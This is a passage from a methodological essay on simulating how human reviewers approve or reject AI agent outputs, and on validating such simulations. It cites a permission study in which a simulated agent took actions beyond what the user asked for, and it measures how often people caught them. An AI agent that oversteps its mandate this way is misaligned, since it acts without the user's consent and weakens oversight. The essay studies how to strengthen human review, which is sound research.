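If the learning rate were a personal trait, people should have had similar rates in all three tasks. The averages after good outcomes were nowhere near each other:

| What participants learned | Learning rate | One success moves an estimate of 0.40 to |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two flowers each butterfly prefers, when the right choice pays off 70% of the time | 0.22 | 0.53 |
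| Which of two boxes holds gold coins, when the right box changes without warning | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Which of three buttons goes with each item, when the right choice always pays off | 0.07 | 0.44 |

A person's learning rate in one task also didn't help predict their rate in another, and forgetting didn't carry over either. Decision noise, meaning how erratically people choose, did carry over in part. People who were noisier in one task tended to be noisier in another, although the link was weaker than the method's precision would have allowed. Average noise, however, was more than three times as high with the boxes as with the butterflies. A researcher could therefore have used one task to guess who would be erratic in the other, but not how erratic they would be.

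Some of this isn't mysterious. When the right box keeps changing, it makes sense to learn fast. The model for the button task also has a separate working memory, so its learning rate covers only what that memory doesn't. Parameters carried over better between tasks that had more in common. (The wide age range may flatter the result for noise, which followed similar age patterns across tasks. Among reviewers of about the same age, there might be less to carry over.)

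So a criterion measured on X-rays and one measured on invoices come from the same formula, but may have little else in common.

### The case for process parameters

One reply is that both objections apply mainly to numbers that summarise behaviour, such as an acceptance rate or a criterion. In a model of the process that produces the behaviour, some parts might stay fixed when the design changes, so a researcher could recalculate only the rest.

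Lucas does this himself. In his example about inflation, producers see the price of their own product rise but can't tell whether all prices are rising. They make more only to the extent that they think their own price has gone up relative to the rest:

extra output = β × θ × unexpected rise in price

β depends on tastes and technology, for example on how easily goods can be stored, and Lucas expects it to be reasonably stable. θ is the share of the unexpected price variation that comes from individual markets. If individual markets and the general price level vary equally, θ is 0.5. If a new policy triples the variance of the general price level, θ falls to 0.25 and producers respond half as strongly, although nothing about their tastes or technology has changed. A forecaster who had fitted only the product of β and θ would miss this, but one who knew β could work it out.

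For reviewers, this would mean fitting the factors behind the criterion: what the reviewer believes about the agent's accuracy, how bad they think a wrong acceptance is, and how quickly experience changes the belief. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gives some support for this. In the study, 240 American adults used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks with ten trials each. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. In each trial, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

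People who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more to it, and those who were more confident in themselves delegated less. Beliefs moved in the right direction after each outcome, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, requires. The team calculated the Bayesian step from what people had said in advance about how one right or one wrong answer would change their minds. The shortfall was broadly similar in all three tasks, as one would hope for a process parameter.

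The one-half figure is probably somewhat too low, because random error in people's advance answers would make people look less responsive than they are. Many of those answers were also unusable, and under the strictest quality check the estimate uses only 3,430 of the 7,200 trials. People chose before seeing the AI's answer, so the study measures their willingness to hand over a task but not their ability to spot a mistake.

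The problem with the reply is that a learning rate is also a process parameter, and it was one of those that didn't carry over in the study by Eckstein and colleagues. People's learning may be more stable when measured against what the task calls for, as Biswas's team did, than as a raw rate, but nobody has shown this for reviewers. For now, the reply is a good reason to try process models, but their parameters have to pass the same tests as any others.

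How much of this matters depends on how much the new design differs from the old one. The five cases below are ordered from easiest to hardest.

### A tested feature in a new order

The easiest case is an agent that shows familiar things in a new order. The adaptive X-ray agent is an example, because participants had already seen all its messages, but in a mixed order.

*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that such predictions can work. In its phone game, a computer-controlled travel agent picks one of seven guest reviews of a hotel and shows the player the review's text. The player then decides whether to go to the hotel, and earns a point for choosing a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. Each agent follows its own strategy. One always sends the best review, and another sends the best review if the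 player went to the hotel last time and an average one otherwise.

The team collected 87,204 decisions from 210 people who played against six agents and 35 other people who played against six different ones. A neural network trained only on the first group correctly predicted 82.6% of the second group's decisions, compared with 77.4% for predictions based on how often people had accepted each review. The team also trained networks on 34 players at a time. Networks trained on people who had met the same agents as the players being predicted were right 81.8% of the time. Accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points lower, at 80.2%, for networks trained on people who had met the other agents.

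Shapira and colleagues also added simulated players to the training data. These players follow a changing mixture of simple rules, such as going if the review sounds good enough or if recent reviews turned out to be honest, and they gradually get better at the game. Adding them raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.6% overall, and from 53.7% to 60.8% on the hardest 15% of decisions. The second gain is partly due to how the team chose the hard decisions. They used the ones on which versions of the network trained without simulated players disagreed. On the decisions that were hard for the network trained with simulated players, the gain was 4.3 points instead of 7.1.

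The simulated players worked better as a supplement to human data than as a replacement for it. A network trained only on them got 78.6% right, hardly better than going by the review alone. Adding one simulated player per person gave about 30% of the improvement that doubling the number of people would have given. The simulated players helped only if they learned over time. The ones that made the best training data were not the ones that behaved most like people, so better predictions don't show that the simulated players are realistic.

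All twelve agents used the same hotels and reviews, and the team built the agents' strategies from the same few conditions. The network's training data therefore included people's responses to much the same messages, and only the pattern of messages was new.

The order of tasks can still matter. Biswas and colleagues randomized the order of the three tasks and found that for every 10 points higher someone's belief was at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Some of this could come from people who always give high numbers. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the new starting belief when the analysis left out people's belief at the end of that previous task. Because the order was random, this is better evidence of a real carry-over.

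Suppose one person finishes a task believing the AI is right 85% of the time and another finishes believing it is right 45% of the time. The first would start the next task with an estimate about 12 points higher than the second's. By the study's estimates, that difference would lead someone who would otherwise hand over half the time to do so about 55% of the time. This effect is small, but slightly larger than the disclaimer's effect on how often people changed their answers in the X-ray experiment.

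An adaptive agent could also change what the disclaimer means to reviewers. If the agent shows it only to reviewers who have been accepting too much, they may work this out and treat it as criticism, or as a sign that something is wrong with this particular case. Lucas thought that economists could assess policies that follow a stable rule people understand, which suggests that the study should include people who work with the agent's actual selection rule long enough to get used to it. The study should show the disclaimer both in long runs and mixed with other messages. If the tenth disclaimer in a row has the same effect as the first, the simulation can ignore the order of messages.

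### A tested feature with a more accurate agent

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1 has adapted perfectly to an agent that is right 60% of the time, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The company then replaces the agent with one that is right 90% of the time. The reviewer's next decisions depend on what they notice. In the table, the reviewer sees the new agent get nine out of ten right, and weighs the old belief as if it were based on ten earlier outcomes (an invented number).

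| What the reviewer does | Believed accuracy | Criterion | Incorrect outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices nothing | 60% | −0.41 | 46% |
| Updates at half the Bayesian rate | 67.5% | −0.73 | 59% |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 75% | −1.10 | 73% |
| Knows the true accuracy | 90% | −2.20 | 96% |

A simulation with fixed parameters always gives the result in the first row. The half-rate finding by Biswas and colleagues suggests that the second row may be closer to what people do after ten decisions, if they learn whether the agent was right. With more experience, their behavior would match lower rows.

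Even if the disclaimer still adds exactly 0.48 to the criterion, the number of mistakes it prevents will differ. It lowers the share of incorrect outputs accepted by 18 percentage points for the reviewer in the first row, but by only 7 for the reviewer in the last row, because a slightly stricter criterion makes little difference to someone who accepts nearly everything.

People don't always adjust, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. For another, a language model let eight actions through automatically and passed on the other ten, including all seven out-of-scope ones. This filter raised the out-of-scope share of the actions people reviewed from 39% to 70%,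 as if they were working with a much worse agent.

A reviewer with a d′ of 1 who adapted perfectly would go from approving 48% of the out-of-scope actions to approving 9%. The two groups actually approved 40% and 46%. That small rise could easily be chance, but it is far from the predicted fall. A simulation that assumed no adjustment would have been more accurate than one that assumed full adjustment. Participants saw only ten prompts and didn't see a review of the agent's actions until the end, so they had little opportunity to notice. Lucas's objection may therefore matter less during the first hour with a new design than over the first year.

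Sensitivity, however, did change. People who saw every action approved 94% of the 11 required ones. People with the filter decided on only three required actions, and the published averages imply that they approved about 89% of them. Pooling each group's decisions gives a d′ of 1.81 without the filter and 1.31 with it. The reviewers may have been just as able in both groups, because the filter probably removed the actions that were easiest to approve and left a harder set. Since d′ depends on the requests as well as the person, a designer can't assume it will hold for an agent that sends different requests.

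To predict a feature's effect with a more accurate agent, researchers should measure that effect at two or more levels of accuracy, including one close to the new agent's. Participants should learn about mistakes as often as they would at work, and after the same delay. Asking participants how accurate they think the agent is also helps, because their answers show which row of the table applies to them.

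### Two tested features combined

A designer who has measured two features separately may want to add up their effects. Under signal detection, this is slightly wrong even in the best case. If two pieces of evidence are independent and a reviewer uses both perfectly, the squares of their sensitivities add:

combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1 with the plain prompt, and each of two new lines of information would also give a d′ of 1 alone. Adding either line to the prompt raises the total to 1.41. With both lines, the formula gives 1.73, which is less than the 1.83 predicted by adding the two gains of 0.41. If both lines reveal the same fact, the total stays at 1.41. Measuring each line separately doesn't determine where the actual value falls between 1.41 and 1.73, and it could be below 1.41 if people stop reading a crowded screen.

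The third group in the permission study shows how far wrong a sensible prediction can go. Before the day began, these 35 people wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, setting whether the agent should go ahead, ask, or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so in effect the design combined rules with the same prompts the first group had seen.

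Suppose a designer knew these rules in advance and simulated the prompts using the first group's approval rate for each action. The simulation would predict that the new design blocks 61% of out-of-scope actions, close to the first group's 60%. It actually blocked 40%. People approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group, and they approved each of the seven actions more often.

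If strict people wrote "never" rules and left mostly lenient people to see the prompts, the approval rate at the prompts would rise, but the total share blocked should have stayed the same if people otherwise behaved as usual. Having written rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the permission study can't confirm this because it compares whole designs. The researcher also recruited some of the group with written rules after random assignment had ended. In the original random sample the gap was even larger, but only 16 people had written rules.

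The direct way to justify a prediction about combining two features is to test people on agents with neither feature, each one alone, and both. Measuring how much two features interfere with each other takes about four times as many people as measuring the average effect of one feature with the same precision. If there are many features, testing every pair may be impossible, so it's better to test the combinations that perform best in the simulation.

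### A feature nobody has seen

A feature that nobody has measured has no fitted effect, so the designer has to assume how far it moves d′ and c. Even if all the other parameters come from real reviewers, the results will mostly reflect this assumption.

The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues sent messages of a kind already in the training data, so they are not a counterexample. If one of them had offered the player a refund, the training data would not have shown how people respond to that.

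A simulation can still show how strong the effect would have to be. With the plain prompt in the approval study by Hossain's team, d′ was 1.26, the criterion c was −0.75 and people approved 55% of unsafe requests. To bring this down to 40%, a warning that only makes people stricter would have to raise the criterion by about 0.37, which would also reduce approvals of harmless requests from 92% to 84%. The rearranged screen, with far more information, raised the criterion by 0.57. It seems optimistic to expect two thirds of that from one line of text, so the designer might drop the idea even without knowing the warning's actual effect.

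To make a prediction, the designer needs either at least a small pilot or a model that takes a feature's content as input and has already predicted the effects of several held-out features. With 20 people per screen, the approval study measured the change in the criterion to within about ±0.27 at best, just enough to distinguish a shift of 0.37 from no shift. If the model's held-out features were all disclaimers, its success would support a prediction about another disclaimer, but not about an undo button.

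### The same feature after months of use

Most of the studies here observed people for an hour or less. Biswas's participants had ten trials per task. The permission study covered one scripted day, and its author cautions against generalising to long-term use. Over months, reviewers learn how the agent behaves, get used to the screen and develop shortcuts. Reviewers of AI-written code approved more and commented less over about seven months, for reasons that are still unclear.

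Lucas discusses a method that the economists Cooley and Prescott proposed for forecasting when parameters drift. It treats each parameter as a random walk, whose value changes by a small random step each period. Refitting the model regularly then gives good forecasts for the near future, but the steps accumulate, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of time.

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.41, and c changes each week by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure). The 95% range for the share of incorrect outputs this reviewer accepts is about 42% to 50% next week and 28% to 66% after half a year. These ranges account only for random drift. If reviewers steadily become more lenient, a random-walk forecast will also be consistently too low.

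Predicting a disclaimer's effect after six months therefore requires data from people who have worked with it for about that long. A company can collect these data while the agent is in use by randomly withholding the disclaimer from a few reviewers from the start, removing it for a few others later, and including some outputs that it knows to be wrong. Comparing the reviewers who never had the disclaimer with those who still do gives its effect at that point, even if everyone's criterion has drifted. The reviewers who lost it later show whether people who are used to a disclaimer become careless without it.

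## Checks before relying on simulated reviewers

A simulation can go wrong before researchers use it to test a new design. The study may contain too few decisions to estimate the parameters, or a rival model may explain the same choices but imply something different about the agent feature. The checks below start with the easiest. Parameter recovery and model recovery need only a computer, so researchers can do them before recruiting anyone. The later checks need human data, and one needs participants to come back weeks later. If a simulation fails a check, it's better to fix the problem before moving on to the next one.

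### Parameter recovery

Parameter recovery tests whether the fitting would work if the model were exactly right. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give a simple recipe, which for reviewers looks like this:

1. Pick true values of d′ and c for a few hundred simulated people.
2. Let each of them judge exactly as many correct and incorrect outputs, with each feature, as the real participants will.
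3. Fit the model with the program that will later fit the real data.
4. Plot the estimates against the true values.

Suppose d′ and c each have a true standard deviation of 0.5 across people, and everyone judges six correct and four incorrect outputs per feature, as in the X-ray experiment. With the standard errors worked out earlier, 0.85 for d′ and 0.43 for c, the correlation between true and estimated values is about 0.51 for d′ and 0.76 for c. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* calls such correlations poor below 0.5, fair up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that, so d′ is barely fair and c is barely good. Raising the correlation for d′ to 0.9 would take about 125 outputs per feature.

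A designer usually cares more about how much a feature changes c than about c itself, but the change is much harder to recover. If a disclaimer's effect on c varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between true and estimated effects is only 0.31. A paper could therefore report good recovery for c even though its estimates are a poor guide to who responds to a disclaimer.

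The correlation also depends on which true values the researcher picks, because widely spread values are easier to tell apart. Wilson and Collins recommend matching the range found in real data. To do this, *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* uses parameter estimates from its participants as the true values, and *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* draws them from distributions fitted to such estimates. But raw estimates are more spread out than the true values behind them. In the example above, using them would raise the correlation for d′ from 0.51 to 0.76 without any extra decisions. Drawing the values from a fitted hierarchical model avoids most of this problem.

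A high correlation can also hide a bias, such as the pull towards zero that comes from correcting hit rates of 0 or 1, so the plot is worth checking. Wilson and Collins also suggest checking whether the estimates are correlated with each other when the true values aren't. With six correct and four incorrect outputs, the estimates will be correlated because the false-alarm rate is noisier than the hit rate. A false-alarm rate that is low by chance raises both d′ and c, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.23. A designer who didn't know this might conclude that skilled reviewers are stricter.

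When parameter recovery fails, Wilson and Collins first suspect a bug in the code. If there isn't one, the study needs more decisions per person, a simpler model or a hierarchical one. A narrower claim may also be enough, since a study that can't recover each person's parameters can often still recover the average effect of a feature. Successful recovery shows only how well the method works in the best case, because the simulated people follow the model exactly and real people won't.

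### Model recovery

Model recovery checks whether the data could distinguish between rival models. The researcher simulates data from each model, fits all the models to each data set, and counts how often the model that generated the data comes out best. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, for example, the correct model came out best in 104 of 120 simulated data sets for one account of people's behaviour and in 101 of 120 for another.

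These counts don't give the chance that a winning model is the true one. Wilson and Collins simulated five models of how people choose between two slot machines. When the data came from a model that presses buttons at random, that model always won. But it also won on many data sets from the other models, so if it fits a real person best, the chance that it's the right one is only 54%. The most complicated model won on only 30% of its own data sets, but when it won on any data set, it was the right one 97% of the time. In the CoAX study of explanations, about 14% of participants looked like random guessers. Some of them may have had a strategy that 18 decisions were too few to reveal.

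For reviewers, an obvious rival to signal detection is a model without any evidence scale. The reviewer recognises a certain share of outputs for what they are, good or bad, and guesses about the rest. Both models can be fitted to the reviewer from the earlier example, who accepted 18 of 20 correct and 12 of 20 incorrect recommendations without a disclaimer, and 16 and 8 with one:

| | Signal detection | Recognise or guess |
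|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | d′ = 1.03, c = −0.77 | Recognises 30%, accepts 86% of the rest |
| Disclaimer | d′ = 1.09, c = −0.29 | Recognises 40%, accepts 67% of the rest |

Both models reproduce all four acceptance rates perfectly with the same number of parameters, so we can't use fit scores to choose between them. But according to signal detection, the disclaimer made the reviewer stricter and hardly any better at spotting errors, whereas according to the other model, it helped them recognise a third more of the outputs.

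The designer can choose between the models by collecting data on which their predictions differ. Suppose a bonus for caution makes this reviewer, still without a disclaimer, accept only 30% of incorrect outputs. Signal detection predicts that the reviewer will still accept 69% of correct ones, while the other model predicts 60%. A few hundred decisions under such a bonus could be enough to tell which model fits better. If the designer can't collect them, they should simulate with both models and trust only conclusions that hold under both.

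### Patterns the fitting did not use

A model that fits better than other models can still be a bad simulator. *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) compares this to weather forecasting. "Tomorrow will be like today" is a decent forecast, but it can't generate a realistic year of weather because each prediction depends on the actual weather of the day before.

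They demonstrate this with choices from a simulated learner that had to find out which of two symbols paid off more often. After 15 trials, the better symbol became the worse one. They fitted two crude models to these choices. One tends to repeat its last choice whatever the outcome. The other tends to repeat a choice that paid off and switch after one that didn't. The repeating model fitted better because the learner often repeated choices. But when that model ran by itself, without the learner's choices as input, it didn't respond to the reversal at all.

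A model of how users respond to approval prompts could easily be accurate overall and still fail to predict rejections. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts, so a simulated user who approves everything will predict 97% of decisions correctly. It will also reject none of the dangerous commands, whereas real testers rejected 13.6% of them.

To run the check, researchers write down a few patterns before fitting the model and don't use them in the fit. Examples include how acceptance changes after a reviewer discovers a mistake, how it changes over the session, and how many reviewers accept nearly everything. The researchers then simulate the whole study from scratch with the fitted parameters and analyse the result exactly as they analysed the human data. In the survey by Palminteri and colleagues, up to 82% of modelling studies reported no simulations of this kind.

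The simulated people may not show the pattern that real people show, or they may perform better than real people. Wilson and Collins give an example in which a model assigned high likelihood to a learner's choices, but the learners simulated from it performed far better than the real one. In both cases the designer needs to add a mechanism to the model or use a different model. Palminteri and colleagues point out that a model that can't produce a known pattern is conclusively wrong about that pattern, but producing it doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the next one.

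### What 7,200 decisions in a driving simulator show

*Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drift diffusion model that fit its data very closely, so the study is useful for judging how much can be concluded from a good fit. Thirty people each watched 240 clips of a simulated self-driving car approaching an obstacle. After each clip they had six seconds to press "trust" or "distrust", and then saw whether the car succeeded. The clips covered five traffic scenarios of increasing difficulty, and the car succeeded 50%, 70% or 90% of the time in different blocks.

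The team fitted the model separately to each of the 15 combinations of scenario and reliability, using four parameters each time. Decision times simulated from the fitted models closely matched the real ones, which is solid evidence that drift diffusion can describe such decisions. The fitted drift rose with reliability in every scenario, which makes sense because participants learned how each clip ended.

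Ding and colleagues compared the simulated times with the same decisions they had used for fitting, and each combination had its own parameters. They write that the results indicate "good generalizability", but the study did not test predictions for a new person, scenario or level of reliability.

The published parameters allow a rough test of the last of these. Suppose the team had never run the blocks with 70% reliability, and had predicted them by taking the midpoint between the parameters for 50% and 90%. A much simpler prediction would skip the model and take the midpoint between the two rates of trust:

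| Scenario | Trust at 70% reliability, from its own fit | Midpoint of the parameters | Midpoint of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 94% | 84% |
| 2 | 85% | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | 79% | 86% | 75% |
| 4 | 79% | 90% | 74% |
| 5 | 74% | 85% | 69% |

The model fits all 15 combinations closely, but it did slightly worse than a simple midpoint at predicting five of them from the other ten, missing by 7.1 percentage points on average compared with 5.4. It came closer than the midpoint in the first two scenarios and missed by more in the other three. The rates here come from the fitted models, not from a count of button presses, and a better way to interpolate the parameters might exist.

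Ding and colleagues' risk estimates also depend on the assumption that people trust the car equally often whether or not it is about to fail (d′ = 0), which the fit doesn't test. In the third scenario with 70% reliability, participants trusted the car 79.1% of the time, and the car failed 30% of the time. Ding and colleagues multiply the two to get a 23.7% chance of over-trust. If d′ were 1 and the overall rate of trust were the same, the chance would be 17%. They knew how each clip ended, so they could have counted cases of over-trust directly.

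### New people

The next check is to fit the simulated population to some people's decisions and test how well it predicts other people's. The data has to be split by person, because fitting the model to some of a person's decisions would make the rest easier to predict.

For someone whose data wasn't used to fit the model, the best prediction is the average acceptance rate, so individual predictions give researchers little to test. It is more useful to test how widely the model predicts acceptance rates will vary between reviewers. If the simulated population implies that 11% of reviewers approve more than 80% of unsafe requests, researchers can simulate short sessions from it and compare the number of very lenient sessions with the number among new people. If the simulation produces too many or too few, the simulated spread is wrong or the real population contains a separate group, such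 as people who never read the prompt.

Researchers can also give the model each new person's first ten decisions and have it predict the rest. With the figures from the recovery example, using the group average as the estimate would miss a person's true criterion by about 0.5, and an estimate from their ten decisions alone would miss by 0.43. A hierarchical estimate, which combines the two, should miss by about 0.33. If the hierarchical estimate does no better than the group average in practice, the program has learned nothing useful from those ten decisions, and neither would an adaptive agent.

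A model can predict new people's answers well without capturing how agent features affect their decisions. In the X-ray experiment, people changed their answers 26%, 23% and 22% of the time with the three versions of the agent. A model that ignored the version and always predicted the average would be within 2.4 percentage points of each rate.

*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) found that including treatment descriptions made a clinical trial simulator less accurate on some outcomes. The study collected 9,996 comparisons between treatment groups from 7,207 registered trials, and trained the simulator on the older ones to predict the newer ones. On outcomes such as the share of patients who recovered, the simulator reduced error by 21% compared with always predicting the average effect, while a copy trained without any description of the treatment reduced it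 by 30%. Both had learned what results are typical for a given disease and type of trial.

Koyun's test carries over easily. Researchers train a second copy of the model on data that don't record which feature each reviewer saw, and calculate

feature skill = 1 − (squared error with the feature shown) / (squared error with the feature hidden)

The registry-trained simulator scored −0.12. A language model given the trial plans scored 0.20, and swapping the treatment and control groups reversed the sign of its prediction in 86% of cases, so its predictions depended at least partly on the treatment. A reviewer simulation with a feature skill of zero can't help anyone choose between two screens, though it may be fine for estimating how many requests people will approve in a day.

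### A held-out feature and two simple baselines

One check is to leave out all the data on one feature, fit the model to the rest, and predict the data left out, repeating this for each feature in turn. Signal detection alone can't be tested this way, because the test requires a model that takes a description of the feature as input, such as the length of the explanation bars in CoAX or the text of the message.

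The prediction has to be more accurate than assuming either that the feature has no effect or that it has the average effect of the features already measured. If the request for more information were held out of the X-ray data, assuming no effect would miss by 4 points. Assuming the average effect would miss by only 1, because the only other feature, the disclaimer, has an effect of 3 points. A model would have to be very accurate to improve on that. With only two or three features, it could also do so by luck, so the test needs more features.

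*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows that predicting no effect can easily pass a test of agreement with human results. The paper re-examines GPT-4's predictions for 156 effects from 51 survey experiments. A prediction counted as agreeing if the uncertainty interval around the difference between it and the human result stayed within 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed for 58 effects. Predicting "no effect" every time would have passed for 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 passed.

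GPT-4's predictions had some value. They passed for 16 effects where predicting "no effect" failed, while a simulation that didn't respond to the treatments at all would have passed for between one and two such effects. Those 16 are the evidence of that value, and the total of 58 is of very little use to a designer.

The sum behind this is short enough to do before running any simulation. If δ is the largest acceptable gap, a prediction passes when

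gap between prediction and human result + 1.645 × standard error of the gap < δ

Even a perfect prediction can't pass unless the margin δ is larger than 1.645 times the standard error of the human result. In the approval study by Hossain's team, the rearranged screen led to 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals than the chronological log, with a standard error of about 6 points. So no simulation could pass with a margin below about 10 points, which is already wider than the effect. A simulation that predicted no difference would be off by the full 7.9 points, yet it would pass with a margin above about 18. These data therefore can't validate any simulation of the difference between those two screens, and a designer who wants to try needs more volunteers first.

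If a model fails to beat the baselines, the designer can still simulate the features people have already seen. For a new feature, the average effect is then the most defensible guess.

### The same people a few weeks later

Retest reliability shows whether a fitted parameter reflects a stable trait of the person or only how they behaved that day. To measure it, researchers bring the same people back after some weeks and fit the model to each session separately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) did this with 31 people who typed in two clinic sessions. Differences between people accounted for 90% of the variance in the fitted parameter, and differences between sessions for the other 10%.

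Even so, one person's estimate varied between sessions with a standard error of 0.43. To be 95% sure that somebody has changed, the two estimates must differ by more than

1.96 × √2 × standard error

which came to 1.2 units. By coincidence, 0.43 is also the standard error of a reviewer's c after ten decisions. A reviewer's criterion would therefore have to move by 1.2 before ten decisions in each session could show that it had moved at all. For comparison, from the plain prompt to the rearranged screen, the average criterion rose by 0.57.

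A low correlation between sessions can mean that the study has too few decisions or that people change from one session to the next. If the true standard deviation of c is 0.5, ten decisions per session would give a correlation of only about 0.57 even if nobody changed. Comparing two halves of the same session helps distinguish these causes. If the halves disagree as much as the sessions do, the study has too few decisions. If only the sessions disagree, people change between them, and the simulated reviewers should too.

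People's inconsistency also limits how well any simulation of individuals can do. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that when 2,058 people answered the same survey questions about four weeks apart, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.61 after the average answer to each question was removed. Predictions from a perfect model of everything stable about these people would therefore correlate at only about 0.78 with their answers on a particular day. Nobody seems to have measured this limit for reviewers' decisions yet.

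How much instability matters depends on the agent. Showing everyone the same screen requires only a stable average, but an agent that remembers which feature works best for each reviewer requires the differences between features to be stable within each person, which is a hard condition to meet.

### Does the ranking survive other assumptions?

Every simulation contains numbers that nobody measured. The designer should list them, choose a believable range for each, and rerun the comparison of designs across those ranges to see whether the same design always performs best.

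The share of unsafe requests is a good assumption to vary first. If approving an unsafe request is as bad as refusing a safe one, the rates from the approval study make the rearranged screen better than the plain prompt when more than 16% of requests are unsafe, and worse below that. If only 1% are unsafe, the rearranged screen is still better if an unsafe approval is at least 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. Most companies would probably accept that ratio for a payment to a stranger but not for renaming a file. The ranking of the two designs therefore depends on how common unsafe requests are and how much worse it is to approve one than to refuse a safe request.

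The same check should account for uncertainty about the fitted parameters. The repeated draws of population values described earlier also show how often each design ranks first. The rearranged screen would lead to fewer unsafe approvals than the chronological log in about 91% of draws. That may be enough to decide which screen to test first, but the choice would be wrong about one time in eleven.

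If the ranking of designs changes within the believable range, the designer knows what to measure next. If the change comes from the choice of decision model, more data of the same kind won't help, and the study needs a condition in which the models' predictions differ.

### Three features that make no difference

Adaptive agents need one more check, because of the false gain that noisy estimates produce. To find out how large it is, researchers can simulate people for whom adaptation can't possibly help:

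1. Give every simulated person a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.41 with all three features. They accept 46% of incorrect outputs whatever the agent shows them.
2. Add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.43 to c, separately for each feature. This is what ten decisions per feature would do.
3. Treat the three noisy values as the person's real criteria, as a simulation built from raw estimates does.
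4. Let an adaptive agent that wants stricter reviewers pick the feature with the highest c for each person.
5. Compare this agent with one that always shows the first feature.

On average, the largest of the three errors is about 0.36, so the criterion appears to rise from −0.41 to −0.05 and the share of incorrect outputs accepted appears to fall from 47% to 33%. With real people, the adaptive agent would change neither the criterion nor the share. (The share starts at 47% because the errors shift the average slightly.)

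A significance test would correctly show that the simulated criteria differ, but it can't show that the differences came from estimation error. With 118 simulated reviewers, the rise of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the t value would be nearly 10.

The false gain grows with the number of features, to 0.50 for five and 0.66 for ten. It is also larger for sensitivity, because estimating d′ from ten decisions leaves an error of 0.85. People with a true d′ of 1 and a c of 0 who judge equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs are right 69% of the time. If the agent picks the feature with the highest estimated d′ for each person, they will appear to be right 79% of the time.

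Subtracting the false gain from the simulated one doesn't recover the real gain. Suppose the features do affect people differently, and each person's criterion varies between features with a standard deviation of 0.2. The adaptive agent would then appear to raise c by 0.40. Subtracting the gain it appears to make when the features make no difference would leave only 0.04, while the real gain would be 0.07.

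A better remedy is to split each person's decisions into two halves. The agent chooses a feature using estimates from one half, and the simulated reviewer behaves according to estimates from the other. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the false gain averages zero. Drawing reviewers from a hierarchical model also works if the model estimates how much the effects of features vary between people and allows that estimate to be near zero. Anyone who reports a gain from adaptation should also report the gain with identical features.

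### The test on people

Once a simulation passes these checks, its prediction is worth testing on people. The researchers should write that prediction down before they run the test. Lee et al. (2019) note that more than 100 psychology journals now offer registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's plan before the results exist. A public, dated document provides many of the same benefits. It should state the predicted direction and size of the effect, the rule for excluding participants, and the result that would count against the simulation.

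A simulation can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong, so the two need separate checks. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in an experiment that told people how many Americans want action on global warming. The simulated participants raised their estimates of public support by 0.065 standard deviations, while the real participants raised theirs by 0.351.

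The margin for agreement should depend on the decision being made. If a designer would switch to a new screen for a gain of 4 points but not for 2, an error of 2 points matters, so the margin can't be wider than that. Setting a margin in advance isn't enough. Shao's team set a margin of 0.10 standard deviations for four effects on people's intentions, and the model passed for three. But the human effects were so small that predicting no effect would have passed for all four.

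The simulation can also help to plan the sample. Telling 22% from 26% takes about 1,780 independent decisions per group for an 80% chance of success. Decisions by the same person aren't independent, though. If each person makes m decisions, and two decisions by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the study needs

independent decisions × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The fitted population provides an estimate of ρ, the correlation between decisions by the same person, which most planners have to guess. If reviewers' cut-offs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, ρ is about 0.11 at these rates. With 20 decisions per person, each group then needs 5,500 decisions, or 275 people instead of the 89 needed if decisions were independent. Showing everybody both versions avoids most of this increase. About 80 people making 20 decisions with each version would be enough, as long as the versions affect everyone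 about equally and seeing one doesn't change how people respond to the other. An adaptive agent changes what people see, so it will usually need separate groups.

Planning a study for exactly the effect that the simulation predicts is risky. If the study has 1,780 independent decisions per group and the real difference is 3 points instead of 4, the chance of detecting it falls from 80% to 55%. It's safer to plan for the smallest effect that would change the decision the study is meant to inform. For a complicated study, Wilson and Collins suggest simulating the whole study and fitting the simulated data many times, then counting how often the test detects the effect.

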